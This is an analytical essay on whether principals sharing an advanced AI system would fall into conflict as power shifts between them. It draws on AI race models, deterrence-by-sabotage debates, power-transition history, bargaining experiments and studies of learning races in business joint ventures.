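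*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), criticised the proposal. Mazarr restates its main objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. The first is that the threat is not credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. There is also no obvious threshold at which to attack, and intelligence about a rival's progress will rarely be good enough to justify a war. A state that won the race before being attacked could then block any attack. Each side would also watch the other so anxiously that a misreading could start a war.

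Mazarr also thinks the comparison with the Cold War is backwards. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could disarm the other with a first strike, whereas deterrence by sabotage requires both sides to remain vulnerable to one.

Delaney collected answers to several of these points, drawing partly on a reply to critics by Hendrycks and Adam Khoja. Computing power is still concentrated enough to be fairly easy to damage, and moving it underground would slow the leader down. An unclear threshold can still deter. Russia does not know exactly what would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that nobody would shoot. Sabotage can also start small, which shows where the threshold is and leaves time to negotiate.

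These answers work better for minor covert sabotage than for large attacks. A campaign that escalates slowly also gives the target time to disperse its computers, and a leader can advance in steps too small to justify a response. Such steps could succeed because, in Fearon's model of control taken in slices, B never fights over a small enough loss. The RAND objection to the credibility of a large attack therefore still holds, at least between two nuclear powers.

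Mazarr proposes that the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI, watch each other's progress closely, keep investing so that neither falls far behind, and make their societies and AI systems more resilient. He concedes that the countries trust each other too little for the promises alone to solve the problem. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience and would not restrict the pace of AI.

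Delaney notes that supporters of deterrence by sabotage should want data centres in remote places, with security weak enough for rivals to look in and interfere, while opponents should harden and disperse them. Hardening is a power shift in Powell's terms, because a rival's chance of stopping the project falls from month to month while the work is under way. The rival therefore has a reason to attack before the builders finish.

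### Models of the race

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two identical countries that each choose a careful or an accelerated pace. Exactly one country develops AGI and receives A, while the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance falls to x, which is below a half. If either or both accelerate, the AGI is riskier and each country loses c.

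If its rival is careful, a country gains by accelerating when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

Suppose A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, so the left side is 2. If c = 1, each country gets 6 if both are careful and 5 if both race. If only one races, it gets 7 and its rival gets 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced.

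If c = 3, racing alone brings only 5, so neither country wants to accelerate first. But a country whose rival is already racing bears the cost c anyway and gains 2 by joining, so a race remains a stable outcome too. The countries then have a coordination problem, and each needs to be confident that the other will be careful.

In a version of the model with many rounds, AGI may or may not arrive in each round, and a country can punish its rival for accelerating by accelerating in every later round. If c = 1 and each round's income is the same at either pace until AGI arrives, both countries stay careful as long as the chance of AGI arriving in a given round is below 50%. Above that, the chance to win alone this round outweighs the later punishment. The threat also works only if each country can tell when the other accelerates, so Abraham and colleagues stress verification.

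*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also models the United States and China, but with sabotage as an option. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, yet in the one-round version both countries sabotage each other. Adding destabilising "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry worse. Adding dangers that build up for everyone, such as misuse or loss of control, makes cooperation against the spread of AGI possible.

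Repetition can therefore help in one model and do harm in the other. These results may be compatible because the countries in Abraham and colleagues' model stay equal until AGI arrives, which keeps the threat of punishment strong. Powell found that once power is shifting, caring about later rounds makes peace harder to keep. In both RAND models, a large danger to both sides favours restraint.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the danger makes restraint the sensible choice for both countries. They assume, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. Rivals would then see a project to build it as a threat to their survival. They might attack if they could not steal the research, and if they could steal it, they would keep pace and the leader would gain little from the race. In a war game the paper cites,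 the countries that were behind regularly turned to direct military conflict. A leader could avoid this risk only if its rivals did not understand the stakes, it could keep the project secret, or the race were so close that its rivals still expected to win.

They call the situation a trust dilemma. In their illustrative payoffs, read in the order that fits their argument, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. A country with these payoffs should hold back if it thinks there is a better than one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, so verification could be far from perfect and still be enough. This conclusion depends on the low payoff for racing alone. A government that thought it could control superintelligence safely would put that payoff much higher and might face a prisoner's dilemma instead.

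Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic promise could change the incentives of states whose survival is at stake, so they rely on verification. Inspectors could show D that R is keeping the deal today, but not that R will still keep it after pulling ahead.

### How serious the risk of war is

Delaney thinks the commitment problem makes war a serious risk. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, Delaney puts the chance that the only state with superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage above 50%. Nobody could then make that state honour its earlier treaties. Other countries would prefer a share of the wealth to risking nuclear war, but they can't be sure of receiving it, so attacking early may be rational. One reader who had studied the question replied that the chance of such an advantage was under 10%, and another expected advanced AI to look mostly like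 a harmless commercial product.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give several reasons to doubt that states would start a preventive war. Policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and will probably dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not eliminate a rival's programme, and it is unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over a rival's apparently harmless activity.

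They also describe how war could still happen. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a state might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, especially if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself rapidly. An AI race would also worsen the dispute over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Covert cyberattacks add to the danger because a government might enter a crisis without knowing that its rival had already compromised its systems.

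Both sides accept that a state might attack if it were sure that a rival would soon dominate it, but they disagree about how likely leaders are to become sure. Leaders' disbelief is the weakest protection, since one striking demonstration could end it. Nuclear retaliation is a much better reason to expect restraint, but it deters missile attacks more than covert sabotage. The evidence so far therefore supports Burdette and Demelash's low estimate of the likelihood of war, but is less reassuring about cyberattacks.

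### When both sides own the AI

Applying these conclusions to a shared AI takes some inference, because the studies assume that each side has its own project. Burdette and Demelash's four variables still apply, but some of their values change. D would not need to hit hundreds of targets in a foreign country. D's engineers know where the system is weak, and D may hold a kill switch, so the RAND objection about credibility is much weaker here. R can eliminate this advantage by removing D's staff, which gives D a reason to act before that happens.

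Joint ownership also means that crude sabotage harms the saboteur. A state that wrecks a foreign data centre loses none of its own output, but if D shut down the shared system for a year, it would lose 0.6 that year and gain only 0.135 from postponing its decline. D therefore has more reason to interfere with the particular upgrade that favours R than to damage the whole system.

The missing threshold is a smaller problem inside a joint project, because D can say in advance that it will respond if R revokes D's access, starts an unexplained training run or changes the objective without a vote. But D's inside knowledge also lets it see sooner, and with more certainty, that it is losing ground, and D can't dismiss a system its own staff helped to build as science fiction. The restraint created by nuclear weapons applies here only to principals that have them, and mostly to open attacks.

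The race models describe what the principals would face after a breakup, so they are mainly relevant to the disagreement point. If a race would be dangerous for everyone, leaving is worth less to both sides and the bargaining range is wider. R can still use its growing strength to demand more within that range.

D may have a legal veto over changes to a shared AI, whereas none of the race models gives a country a veto over its rival's progress. In the table, a permanent veto is worth 6 to D, compared with 5.5 for force. But the veto has to be very reliable. If R may get around it in any year, permanently reducing D's share to 0.45, D will wait rather than use force only if it puts the chance of this in the coming year below about 6%. If conflict reduced D's payoff by 1 instead of 0.5, D would tolerate a chance of up to 22%.

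## Whether declining parties strike first: history and experiments

In these calculations, D attacks whenever attacking is worth slightly more than waiting. Governments have often faced a similar choice, and political scientists have run experiments in which students faced much the same choice with money at stake. The evidence suggests that a party is more likely to fight if it expects to lose power, but that most declining states cope in some other way.

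### Two theories about who attacks

Writers on shifting power often merge two claims with opposite predictions about which side attacks. One is power transition theory, which the political scientist A. F. K. Organski set out in *World Politics* (1958). In this theory, a dominant state keeps the peace, and war comes when a rising state that dislikes the existing order catches up and challenges it. Monteiro and Debs quote Organski's observation that the weaker side started almost all the major wars of the twentieth century.

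The other claim is that declining powers start wars. Jack Levy's work on preventive motivation describes leaders who would rather fight now than risk fighting later on worse terms. Dale Copeland argued in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that the state most likely to start a major war is one that still has the strongest army but expects a steep decline.

Germany in 1914 can support either theory, depending on which rival a researcher compares it with. It was the rising challenger to Britain, but Copeland compares it with Russia, whose growth German leaders expected to leave them the weaker side within a few years. A principal in a project with several members could likewise be gaining on one partner while losing ground to another.

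The theory of commitment problems is consistent with Copeland's argument, because a rising party gains by waiting. Monteiro and Debs offer a reason why a weak but rising state might still attack. A dominant state can restrict the weaker state's access to raw materials and markets, and it cannot commit to letting the weaker state keep its profits, so the weaker state invests too little.

Suppose an investment of I produces an output of 2√I. A state that kept the whole output would invest 1 and gain 1 after subtracting the investment. If it has only a 40% chance of winning a war, it can secure only about 40% of the output in bargaining, so it invests 0.16 and the total gain falls to 0.64, a loss of 0.36 under peace. In the two-period model with δ = 0.9, war breaks out if it would cost the two sides together less than about 0.17 per period. If the state's chance of winning were 80%, the loss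 under peace would be only 0.04, and war would break out only if it cost less than about 0.02 per period. In this model, an imbalance of power causes war without any shift in power.

A junior partner in an AI project could be in this position if the host controlled its chip supply. It might hold back investment for fear that the host would take the proceeds, and then decide it would do better outside the project, even while its share of power was growing.

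Whether Japan was a rising or declining power when it attacked the United States in 1941 depends on the period considered. It had been rising for decades, but the American embargo on oil and scrap metal meant that its forces would weaken over the next year. The shorter period is the relevant one because the commitment problem concerns what a party expects to happen before its next chance to bargain.

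### Counting cases of overtaking

Organski and Jacek Kugler tested power transition theory in *The War Ledger* (1980). They measured power by gross national product and treated two states as equal once the weaker had at least 80% of the stronger one's output. The wars they studied were the Franco-Prussian War, the Russo-Japanese War and the two world wars. They examined 20 cases, each covering a pair of leading contenders over about 20 years. Five of the ten cases in which one contender overtook the other ended in war, compared with none of the other ten.

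The choice of contenders affected this result. Organski and Kugler did not count the United States as a contender before the Second World War, although its economy had passed Britain's much earlier. This was the one modern case of a latecomer overtaking the world's leading economy, and the two countries did not fight.

Houweling and Siccama (1992), in *Escalation to world war*, used a broader set of states. They divided 1816 to 1975 into eight periods, paired every major power with every other, and measured each state's share of the major powers' combined capabilities.

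| Balance of power within the pair | Pairs | Pairs that fought | Share that fought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 75 | 17 | 23% |
| Roughly equal, with no overtaking | 18 | 4 | 22% |
| One state overtook the other | 26 | 12 | 46% |

Pairs of states in which one overtook the other were twice as likely to fight as other pairs. Among the three or four strongest powers the difference was larger, with war in 8 of 17 pairs after an overtaking and in 3 of 19 without one. Equality on its own made no difference. This favours theories about changes in power over theories about how evenly states share it. According to *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025), however, political scientists have reached no consensus on whether parity or preponderance is more likely to trigger disputes.

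The table probably overstates how much evidence there is. Each world war contributes several pairs of states, whose decisions to fight were not independent. The 20-year periods also make it hard to be sure whether the overtaking or the war came first. Lebow and Valentino (2009), in *Lost in transition*, find that power transitions more often result from wars than cause them, and that most transitions have been peaceful.

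The figures also do not show who attacked. By Houweling and Siccama's measure, Germany passed Britain before both world wars. If declining states strike first, Britain should have attacked while it was ahead. But Britain waited both times, and declared war only after Germany had invaded another country.

Another test is closer to the theory of commitment problems because it concerns changes in a state's prospects. The political scientist Charles Doran looked for critical points in each state's share of power, such as a peak, a low or a change in the rate of growth. At such a point, leaders may find that the future they had planned for is no longer likely. In Houweling and Siccama's summary of the results for the top powers, war followed in 11 of the 20 cases with a critical point and in none of the 16 cases without one. This is a strong pattern, though in a small sample. But a researcher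 with the complete figures can identify a turning point much more easily than a leader could at the time, so it is unclear how many of these leaders knew their prospects had changed.

Six of the top powers that went through a transition did not fight another major power in the same period. Three of them were the United States, the Soviet Union and China between 1966 and 1975. Houweling and Siccama attribute the absence of war in these three cases to nuclear deterrence.

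### The Thucydides Trap

The political scientist Graham Allison popularized power transition theory by naming the danger after Thucydides, the Greek historian of the war between Athens and Sparta. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, which Allison's team at Harvard compiled, lists 16 cases in the past 500 years in which a major rising power threatened to displace a major ruling power. Twelve of them ended in war.

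According to the Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology*, the team chose cases by searching standard histories for rivalries between rising and ruling powers. It compared those histories with more specialised accounts and used *The New Cambridge Modern History* to settle large differences of interpretation. The team counted a case as war if fighting killed at least 1,000 people a year. A state could be the ruling power in a region, such as continental Europe, or in one domain, such as the seas.

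The team aimed to include every case since 1500, which would avoid a biased sample. But it acknowledges that there is no agreed measure of national power, so its list depends on what historians described as a rise or a challenge. Historians have written far more about rivalries that led to great wars than about those that faded away.

Some of the choices of cases are hard to explain. The list includes Germany's peaceful rise past Britain and France since the 1990s but omits China's peaceful rise past Japan, Russia, Britain and France. Adding those four cases would lower the share that ended in war from 75% to 60%.

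At least four of Allison's twelve wars began in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, when the great powers were at war 95% of the time, according to *The Past and Future of War*. A rivalry that lasted for decades in that period would probably have included a war whether or not power was shifting. To show that the shift made war more likely, Allison's team would need to compare these rivalries with others between states whose relative power was stable, as Houweling and Siccama did.

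Graduate students and faculty at NYU replicated Allison's project. They objected to using war as the outcome, because it hides everything that happens before the fighting starts, and would have preferred to measure how good relations were between the two states. From their own list of 21 cases, they removed three that they thought were mainly about religion or royal succession, since these had little bearing on relations between the United States and China today. Like Allison, they found a high probability of war, although they found no such wars in what they call the post-Westphalian era. The result therefore holds under some changes to the list, but the replication also relies on historical judgement.

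Other critics reach the opposite result from the same centuries. In Washington Monthly (2016), Richard Ned Lebow and Daniel Tompkins find no war of power transition in Lebow's data on 94 wars since 1648 with a great or rising power on each side. Rising and dominant powers were the most violent states, but they mostly attacked declining great powers and weak third parties. For example, France attacked a declining Spain in the seventeenth century, and Russia the declining Ottoman Empire in the eighteenth.

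Definitions explain most of the gap between twelve and none. Allison's team counts a war if a rising power and a ruling power fought each other. Lebow and Tompkins also consider what historians think the war was about, and they recognise only a few states since 1648 as dominant. They leave out the Dutch Republic, which Allison lists as a ruling power at sea. Few wars could count as wars of transition under such a strict definition. Their data also include only wars, so they cannot show how often a shift in power passed without one.

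Neither count settles whether rising or declining states attack first, but the Belfer Center's case summaries give some indication. France was the ruling power in the 1520s, and its king, Francis I, feared encirclement by the Habsburgs and urged his allies to invade their lands. Of the early cases, this is the closest to a preventive war. In the next case, the rising Ottoman Empire attacked Hungary and then besieged Vienna, which looks more like ordinary conquest.

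In 1630 Sweden, also a rising power, invaded northern Germany. Its king, Gustavus Adolphus, argued that the Habsburgs were coming ever closer and that Sweden should fight on enemy soil before they arrived. The Habsburg general Wallenstein had planned a Baltic fleet, which he regarded as purely defensive because he feared a Swedish intervention. In a simple count of attackers, the invasion would be evidence against the preventive theory because Sweden was rising, but the king's stated fear of a worse position later fits that theory rather well.

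Portugal, by contrast, did not attack when its power declined relative to Spain's. Columbus's voyage of 1492 suddenly shifted the balance towards Spain, and people there heard rumours that the Portuguese king was preparing a fleet to seize the new islands. The two countries instead divided the new lands by the Treaty of Tordesillas in 1494. Neither could easily afford another war, and both monarchs feared excommunication by the pope. The treaty held even after further exploration showed that Spain had received a much better share of the Americas.

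### What Sparta feared

Thucydides' own case, the Peloponnesian War, does not fit neatly as an example of a challenger attacking a dominant state. Lebow and Tompkins write in Washington Monthly that Athens had been extending its influence for some fifty years before the war began in 431 BC, so it was not a newcomer. They add that Persia was stronger than both Athens and Sparta, so Sparta did not dominate the region. They also object to the famous line that the growth of Athens made war "inevitable". They argue that the Greek verb means the Spartans felt pressure to fight, and that Sparta could have chosen otherwise.

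On this translation the passage still gives a preventive motive, because it says that Athens was growing and Sparta was afraid. If Thucydides was right, the war fits Copeland's theory, not Organski's. Lebow and Tompkins go further and argue that the Spartans feared for their rank and self-respect more than for their safety. This is a more serious challenge to the bargaining model, because a state that fights to remain first cannot accept any settlement that makes it second, while one that fears for its safety might accept land, money or hostages.

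A principal could feel the same way about a shared AI. If a government joined a project largely to lead it, extra computing time would not make up for losing the leadership. In the model's terms, part of the stake would be indivisible.

### Decline without war

*Graceful Decline?* (2011), by Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent, identifies 18 cases since 1870 in which a great power fell in the ranking of such powers by economic output. In between 11 and 15 of these cases (61% to 83%), the state retrenched, meaning that it cut its spending or its commitments abroad, or relied more on allies. Six of the 15 possible retrenchers later regained their rank.

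This is good evidence against the idea that decline usually leads to a preventive attack, but weaker evidence against the theory of commitment problems, which predicts war only when the expected shift is large and fast. A state can drop one place in the economic rankings without losing much of its ability to defend itself. Monteiro and Debs describe large and rapid economic shifts as exceedingly rare, so most of these 18 states may never have faced a decline big enough to justify a war.

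Leaders also differ in how much they care about the distant future. The British and French governments of the 1930s had reason to expect Germany to grow stronger, but tried to appease it. Tingley, in *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), quotes Norrin Ripsman and Jack Levy's explanation that democratic leaders tend to have short time horizons, which weakens their motive to act now against a future threat. In the model, such leaders have a low discount factor, which makes peace easier to keep, at least until the threat arrives.

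A single leader can also change position. Levy describes how Bismarck, the German chancellor, at first thought it foolish for a government that expected war to let its enemy choose when it started, but later compared preventive war to "suicide for fear of death". In 1875, when there was talk of war between Germany and France, Britain and Russia warned him not to take more territory from France.

The theory is hard to test statistically because a successful preventive war stops the shift in power that caused it. If a researcher measures only the shifts that took place, a state that attacked in time will seem not to have faced a decline. In *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015), Sam Bell and Jesse Johnson instead estimated the shifts that governments could have expected from information available at the time. They found that war was more likely when the expected shift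 was larger. This is the most direct historical support for the theory, though it relies on their forecasts resembling the ones that governments made.

These studies are compatible. Most declines are too slow or too small to lead to war, and the risk rises with the size of the loss that a government expects. A party to a shared AI should therefore worry less about its partner's gradual decline than about news that makes the partner expect a sudden loss.

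### Attacks on nuclear programmes

A nuclear weapons programme is the nearest historical equivalent to a project that would shift power all at once. Rivals can often detect it before it succeeds, it depends on a limited number of sites, and its success would make later attacks much more dangerous. If declining parties generally struck first, rivals should have attacked many nuclear programmes.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010) covers the period from 1941 to 2000 and counts attacks that governments seriously considered as well as those they carried out. It includes both because a government that planned a strike and then called it off also had a preventive motive. The United States, for instance, considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but let China test a bomb in 1964.

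Fuhrmann and Kreps found that governments were more likely to attack another state's nuclear program, or to consider it, if they had fought that state before, if it was highly autocratic, and if the two had very different foreign policies. The prospect of a rival's new weapon was therefore not enough on its own to prompt an attack. The United States has never planned to bomb British reactors, although British weapons reduced the American lead just as Chinese weapons did. Governments seem to judge from a rival's past conduct whether it would use new strength against them.

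The attacks on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 fit these conditions closely. Israel began its attack on 13 June, two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet. The United States bombed the sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June, and a ceasefire followed two days later. Israel and Iran had exchanged direct fire the year before, and their governments were openly hostile.

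Israel's attack on Iran is a less certain example of a rational response to a known shift in power. American intelligence agencies had judged in March 2025 that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. Israel acted on what Iran might soon be able to do, at a time when earlier fighting had weakened Iran's air defences and its allies. That Israel expected to lose little by attacking may have mattered as much as the expected change in power.

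The strikes also did not end the dispute. Before the war, international inspectors estimated that Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade. After the war, they could not verify where it was. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again at the end of February 2026. An attack that damages buildings but leaves materials and expertise behind may only postpone the power shift, and the attacker must then decide whether to strike again. A principal that destroyed a shared data centre would face the same decision if its partner kept a copy of the model.

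### Laboratory tests

The historical record rarely shows what a declining party expected, what it could have gained by fighting, or how much it cared about the future. A researcher can control all of these in a laboratory, as Tingley did with a version of Fearon's model.

In each round of the game, two anonymous players divided a resource worth 1 point, or $1. One player, R, proposed a division, and the other, D, accepted or rejected it. If D rejected the offer, each player lost 0.2 points and a lottery gave one of them the whole resource for that round and every later round. D's chance of winning the lottery was 0.7 in the first round and 0.3 from the second round on. Both players knew this, and R could not commit to generous offers in later rounds.

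After each round, the computer randomly ended or continued the game. The chance of another round stood in for the discount factor, and was 0.7 in half of the sessions and 0.3 in the other half. Each version had 36 student participants, who first passed a quiz on the rules. Every player met each of the other 11 in the session once, and then the sequence ran a second time. Sessions lasted about an hour, and average earnings, including a $10 show-up fee, were $24 in the longer game (0.7) and $17 in the shorter one.

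In the longer game, D could expect 2.13 points from fighting in the first round. Even if R gave D the entire first point, D could expect only 1.56 from peace, because R would leave D with 0.24 in each later round. According to the theory, D should reject every first offer. In the shorter game, D could expect 0.80 from fighting and should accept any offer of at least 0.73. The table shows how often D rejected R's first offer in the second run, when the players had some experience.

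| Size of the first offer | Rejections in the longer game | Rejections in the shorter game |
|---|---|---|
| All offers | 63% | 51% |
| At least 0.5 | 61% | 45% |
| At least 0.7 | 61% | 35% |

A longer expected future made conflict more common, as the theory predicts and contrary to the usual result in repeated games with stable power. The difference is clear for generous offers but weaker across all offers, where a gap this large would appear by chance about 8% of the time. In the first run, the overall rates were almost equal, at 54% and 55%. The players seem to have learned the game's logic by playing. Tingley also notes that Michael McBride and Stergios Skaperdas, working independently with a different model, found the same effect.

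The exact predictions were much less accurate than the general one. D should have rejected every offer in the longer game but accepted 37%. Perhaps some players hoped that R would stay generous after the shift, although R had no need to. In the shorter game, an adequate offer should have secured peace every time. R's offers averaged only 0.63 in the second run, so R caused many of the rejections by offering too little. But D also rejected about a third of the offers of 0.7 or more, and only a few of these could have been below 0.73. Resentment, a taste for gambling or simple mistakes must account for some of the fighting.

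A more basic limitation is that Tingley changed the length of the future and kept the power shift the same. The longer game was also worth more, averaging 3.3 points in total compared with 1.4 for the shorter one, so the 0.2 points a player lost by fighting were 6% of the total in the longer game and 14% in the shorter one. Conflict may have been more common in the longer game partly because fighting lost a smaller share of the total. A version in which D's chance of winning stayed at 0.7 would show how often players fight when they have no decline to fear.

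Tingley looked for further evidence of learning in an undergraduate course on game theory. Some students played the longer game before a lecture on repeated games and others after it. Those who had heard the lecture were 9% more likely to reject the first offer, but the margin of error ran from 5% less likely to 25% more likely. They did make higher first offers. The lecture used the prisoner's dilemma, yet the students did not simply become more cooperative.

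Kai Quek's *Rationalist Experiments on War* combines experiments with historical analysis. Quek used a crisis bargaining game to test Fearon's explanations separately, checking whether people's choices moved towards or away from the predicted ones. Quek also analysed Japanese leaders' calculations on the eve of the Pacific War. Using both methods makes sense because experiments can show that a mechanism affects people's choices, but documents are needed to show that it was at work in a particular war.

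### How far the evidence applies to principals

Like Tingley's students, principals who share an AI repeatedly divide the output of something they hold in common, and either can end the arrangement. Few of the states in the historical studies had joint property of this kind. The loss from conflict in the game, a fifth of one round's output, is also closer to the loss from leaving a project than to the loss from a war.

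For the same reason, figures on war probably understate how often a declining principal would do something drastic. Allison's team counts a rivalry as peaceful unless fighting kills at least 1,000 people in a year. Such data would not include a principal that withdrew its chips, built a rival system or sabotaged an upgrade, although any of these acts could destroy the agreement. The 61% to 83% of declining great powers that retrenched did not all keep their promises to their partners, since some retrenched by abandoning commitments.

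Timing is another difference. Historical power transitions take decades, during which governments change, alliances form and a declining state can look for help. If an AI system changed the balance of power within a year, its principals would have far less time to retrench.

The students knew the odds exactly because the computer displayed them. Principals would have to estimate how much power an untested system would give each of them, and even historians, looking back, disagree about how to measure the power of states. A principal might therefore notice its decline late, or panic over a decline that was not happening.

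Students may be a poor guide to how experienced officials behave. Tingley acknowledges this, but argues that nobody has given a reason why a longer future should push officials in the opposite direction from students. That argument supports using the experiment to predict which changes make conflict more likely, but not how often conflict will happen. Each student also decided alone and kept the winnings, whereas an official answers to colleagues, lawyers and voters, and may lose office long before the decline arrives.

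The students could not talk to each other, sign a contract, borrow money or call in an outsider. Real principals can do all of these things, and companies can usually go to court. The rejection rates are therefore most relevant to governments that share a system no court could control, and much less relevant to two firms in the same country.

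## Learning races in business joint ventures

When two firms pool their skills, working together can shift the bargaining power between them. Suppose one brings a technology and the other knows the market. If the first learns the market before the second masters the technology, it needs its partner less and can demand a larger share of the profits or leave. Business researchers call this a learning race. The resulting power shift is like those between states, except that the declining firm taught its partner the skills that made the partner stronger.

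Joint ventures resemble a shared AI more than wars do. The partners also have contracts and courts, so their record shows how much of the commitment problem remains when promises are enforceable.

### Who learns faster

The business scholar Gary Hamel examined nine international alliances in *Competition for Competence and Inter-Partner Learning Within International Strategic Alliances* (1991). Some partners learned much better than others, and the difference changed their bargaining power. Hamel therefore doubted that an alliance's longevity was a sign of success, since a firm may leave early because it has learned what it wanted, or stay because it has become dependent on its partner.

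Hamel traced the differences partly to intent. Some firms joined an alliance to acquire a skill, while others wanted to avoid the expense of developing it and made little effort to learn. Learning also depended on openness, which Hamel called transparency. A partner's staff could learn more when they worked alongside the people who had the skill, understood their language and could see how the parts of the work fitted together. The learner also had to be able to absorb what it saw. Staff who saw themselves as teachers learned little, and a firm that had fallen too far behind could not understand what it was shown.

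Hamel thought the daily conduct of an alliance might affect learning more than its legal structure. If that is right, equal rights in a contract would not keep two principals of a shared AI equal. A principal whose engineers work with the training team would learn how to build the next system, while one that only queries the finished model would learn how to use it. Hamel studied nine alliances, which is enough to see how such a race works but not to estimate how common it is.

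According to the study *The Interorganizational Learning Dilemma*, a "good partner" that shares freely invites the other to exploit it. A firm can protect itself by absorbing as much as possible and revealing little, but if both firms do this, neither has much to absorb, and the alliance fails to produce the knowledge it was formed to create.

### Private and common benefits

*The dynamics of learning alliances* (Khanna, Gulati and Nohria, 1998) explains when a partner will behave competitively by distinguishing common benefits from private ones. Common benefits come from what the partners do together and, as *The Scope of Alliances* defines them, go to all participants collectively. Private benefits go to only some participants. If two firms develop a battery together, the profit from selling it is a common benefit. If one of them then uses the chemistry in its own phones, the profit from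 the phones is a private benefit.

Competition is most severe when a firm's private benefits are large compared with its common ones, which depends on what the firm does outside the alliance. Khanna and colleagues define a firm's relative scope as the ratio of the range of business the alliance covers to the firm's whole range of business. A firm with a low relative scope can use what it learns in many businesses outside the alliance.

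Once a firm has learned enough, it keeps its private benefits whether or not it stays in the venture, so it will stay only if the common benefits are worth the cost of staying. Suppose A and B each spend 3 a year on a project until both have learned the other's skill, after which the project brings each of them a profit of g a year. A finishes learning after a year, but B needs two more. With a discount factor of 0.9, A must spend another 3 + 2.7 = 5.7 in today's terms for a future profit worth 8.1g, so it stays only if g is above 0.70.

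B may also become a competitor as it learns. Suppose A can earn 2 a year on its own while only A has both skills, but only 1.2 once B has them too. Helping B finish learning then costs A another 0.8 a year.

| A's situation | Joint profit per year that A needs in order to stay |
|---|---|
| B needs two more years and will not compete | 0.70 |
| B needs two more years and will compete | 1.50 |
| B needs one more year and will compete | 1.13 |

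A slow learner is therefore in more danger of losing its partner than one that has nearly caught up.

If g is 1 and B will compete, A would lose about 4.1 by staying the full two years. B would gain about 12.1, so B could pay A 5 to stay and both would be better off. But if B pays everything now, A can take the money and withdraw its engineers. If B instead promises to pay after it has learned, it will have no reason to pay by then. The profitable deal fails because neither side can make a credible promise, as can also happen between R and D.

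*A note on the dynamics of learning alliances* (2000) objects that the framework relies on simple economic models and is somewhat disconnected from how firms manage alliances. The objection is fair, because managers seldom know when they have finished learning, and a partner's skills keep changing while they study them. The numerical results show which conditions make a partner more likely to leave, but no firm could use them to calculate exactly when to leave.

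### When a contribution loses its value

Firms often form international joint ventures because the foreign firm does not know the country, while its local partner knows the customers, suppliers and officials. Inkpen and Beamish, in *Knowledge, bargaining power, and the instability of international joint ventures* (1997), argue that such ventures become unstable when bargaining power shifts between the partners. Once the foreign firm has learned enough about the country, it no longer depends on the local firm, and the original bargain loses its purpose. The local partner is safer if it also contributes something that the foreign firm can't easily acquire.

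Principals of a shared AI could face the same problem. If D contributes a set of medical records, R may need D much less after the model has learned from them, whereas if D supplies electricity or chips, R needs D again for every training run. D should therefore be wary of agreeing to give everything at the start and receive its share over many years. It could instead release its data in parts, or keep supplying new data that the system needs to stay useful.

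### How often ventures end, and why

By most counts, fewer than half of all alliances succeed, although researchers measure success in very different ways. McKinsey consultants Joel Bleeke and David Ernst reviewed 49 cross-border alliances in 1991. Both partners had succeeded in 51% of them and both had failed in 33%. One of the parents bought more than three-quarters of the alliances that ended. In 1995 Bleeke and Ernst put the median life of an alliance at about seven years and reported that nearly 80% of joint ventures ended in a sale by one of the partners.

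Learning races could explain these figures, since a firm that no longer needs its partner would want to buy it out, but other explanations fit equally well. Bruce Kogut studied 92 joint ventures in American manufacturing and argued in 1991 that firms often use a venture to test a new market cheaply, with the option of buying the rest later. One partner was more likely to buy the venture when its market grew unexpectedly, while an unexpected shortfall did not make the partners more likely to dissolve it. On this account, many buy-outs are successes that both partners had allowed for. Inkpen and Beamish separate such buy-outs from instability, which they define as a major change that is "unplanned and premature" from at least one partner's point of view, but counts of ended ventures rarely include what the partners had planned.

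A better test follows firms that people suspected of racing. In the 1980s, American commentators warned that Japanese companies were using joint ventures as Trojan horses, to take their partners' knowledge and then leave. Hennart, Roehl and Zietlow (1999), in *‘Trojan horse’ or ‘Workhorse’?*, collected full data on Japanese firms with joint ventures in the United States, tracked the ventures over time, and found that the Japanese partners did not behave as the commentators had warned.

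Hennart, Roehl and Hagen (2002) looked for the same behaviour in how the firms expanded. If a joint venture had been a way to extract an American partner's knowledge, the Japanese firms that started with one might have grown differently from those that entered the country alone, but the researchers found no evidence of a difference.

The rival explanation is cooperative specialisation, in which each partner keeps to what it does best and has a lasting reason to stay. *Comparative evolution of Japanese–European joint ventures in Japan and Europe* (2010) compares what the two explanations predict about the survival of ventures. A Trojan horse partner should dissolve the venture as soon as it has what it wants, while ventures between specialists should be stable.

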